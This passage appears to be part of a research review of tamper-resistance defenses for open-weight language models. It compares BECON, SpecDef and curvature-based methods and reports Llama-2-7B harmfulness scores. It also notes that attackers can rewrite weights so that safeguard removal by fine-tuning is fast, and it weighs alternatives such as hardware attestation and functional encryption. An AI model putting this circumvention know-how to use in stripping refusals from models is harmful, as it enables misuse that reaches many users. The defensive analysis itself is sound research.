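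BECON's limited guarantee depends on gradients and curvature, which change when an attacker rewrites the weights, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Even so, a slowdown at the released weights offers little protection if an attacker can use little compute to rewrite the same model into a form that trains quickly. Anyone testing such a defense should try several rewrites and report the fastest attack.

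*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is more tentative about this whole family of methods. It suggests only that there might be fundamental limits to how deeply post-training methods can remove unwanted knowledge. It recommends training models against a wider range of tampering attacks, perhaps for longer or during pretraining. Its uncertainty about these limits seems about right for methods that change the model's function.

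### Safety and security

How much the limit matters depends on whom the defense is supposed to stop. Rosati and colleagues use "safety" for accidental misuse and "security" for deliberate attacks. A company that weakens a model's refusals while adapting it to customer service has a safety problem, and so does a developer whose reinforcement learning happens to reward unsafe behavior.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. The framework, a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, lists the unintended loss of safeguards during harmless fine-tuning as an accident risk and their deliberate removal as a misuse risk.

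The theorems hardly matter for safety against accidental damage, since a user who isn't trying to remove safeguards has no reason to rewrite the weights to do so. But SpecDef is poorly suited to this use because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Users who need to adapt the model will remove the lock or choose another model, leaving them without that protection.

BECON suits this case better because it leaves harmless fine-tuning possible. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 50 of them harmful and the rest mathematics, a mix that a careless user could submit without checking. The harmful score was 2.00 with BECON and 10.68 with plain safety training. With clean data, however, the scores were 1.86 and 2.05, so there was almost no accidental damage for BECON to prevent. A better test of its value for safety would use harmless datasets known to erode refusals.

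Rosati and colleagues expect that even a large increase in training cost would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wants to develop weapons. It may not stop even the less capable attackers from misusing a model, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a single modified copy can spread to many users, so one capable attacker can do the work for all the others. Higher training costs are also least likely to deter well-resourced actors, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among them, since running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial compute and expertise.

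Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious capability thresholds for releasing open weights, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model afterwards. A curvature defense gives no good reason to relax those thresholds. The developer should evaluate what the model can do after a competent attacker has removed the defense and fine-tuned it.

### Keeping the weights out of the attacker's hands

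For security guarantees, Rosati and colleagues point to methods that don't depend on the speed of training, and name three as topics for future work:

- Hardware attestation lets a chip prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running. A developer could use it to give the decryption key only to machines that run the model without revealing its weights.
- Functional encryption gives the holder of a key the result of one particular computation on encrypted data and nothing else. In principle, a user could get the model's answers without being able to read or train it.
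- Model compilation would turn the network into a program that is easy to run but hard to convert back into trainable weights.

They don't work out a design for any of these. Functional encryption is the furthest from use, because existing schemes are practical only for computations much simpler than running a language model.

All three would also make the model less open. Tse and colleagues say the main benefits of open release include interpretability research, which needs direct access to the weights, and adaptation to less common languages. A sealed model would still run on the user's own machine, which helps people with confidential data or a poor internet connection, but most of the other benefits would be lost. Sealing the model would not stop distillation either.

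Rosati and colleagues also suggest making curvature defenses harder to reverse by adding other defenses, such as gradient obfuscation, which makes the attacker's gradients unreliable. But earlier in the same paper, they reject obfuscation as a defense on its own because previous work had shown that attackers defeat it easily.
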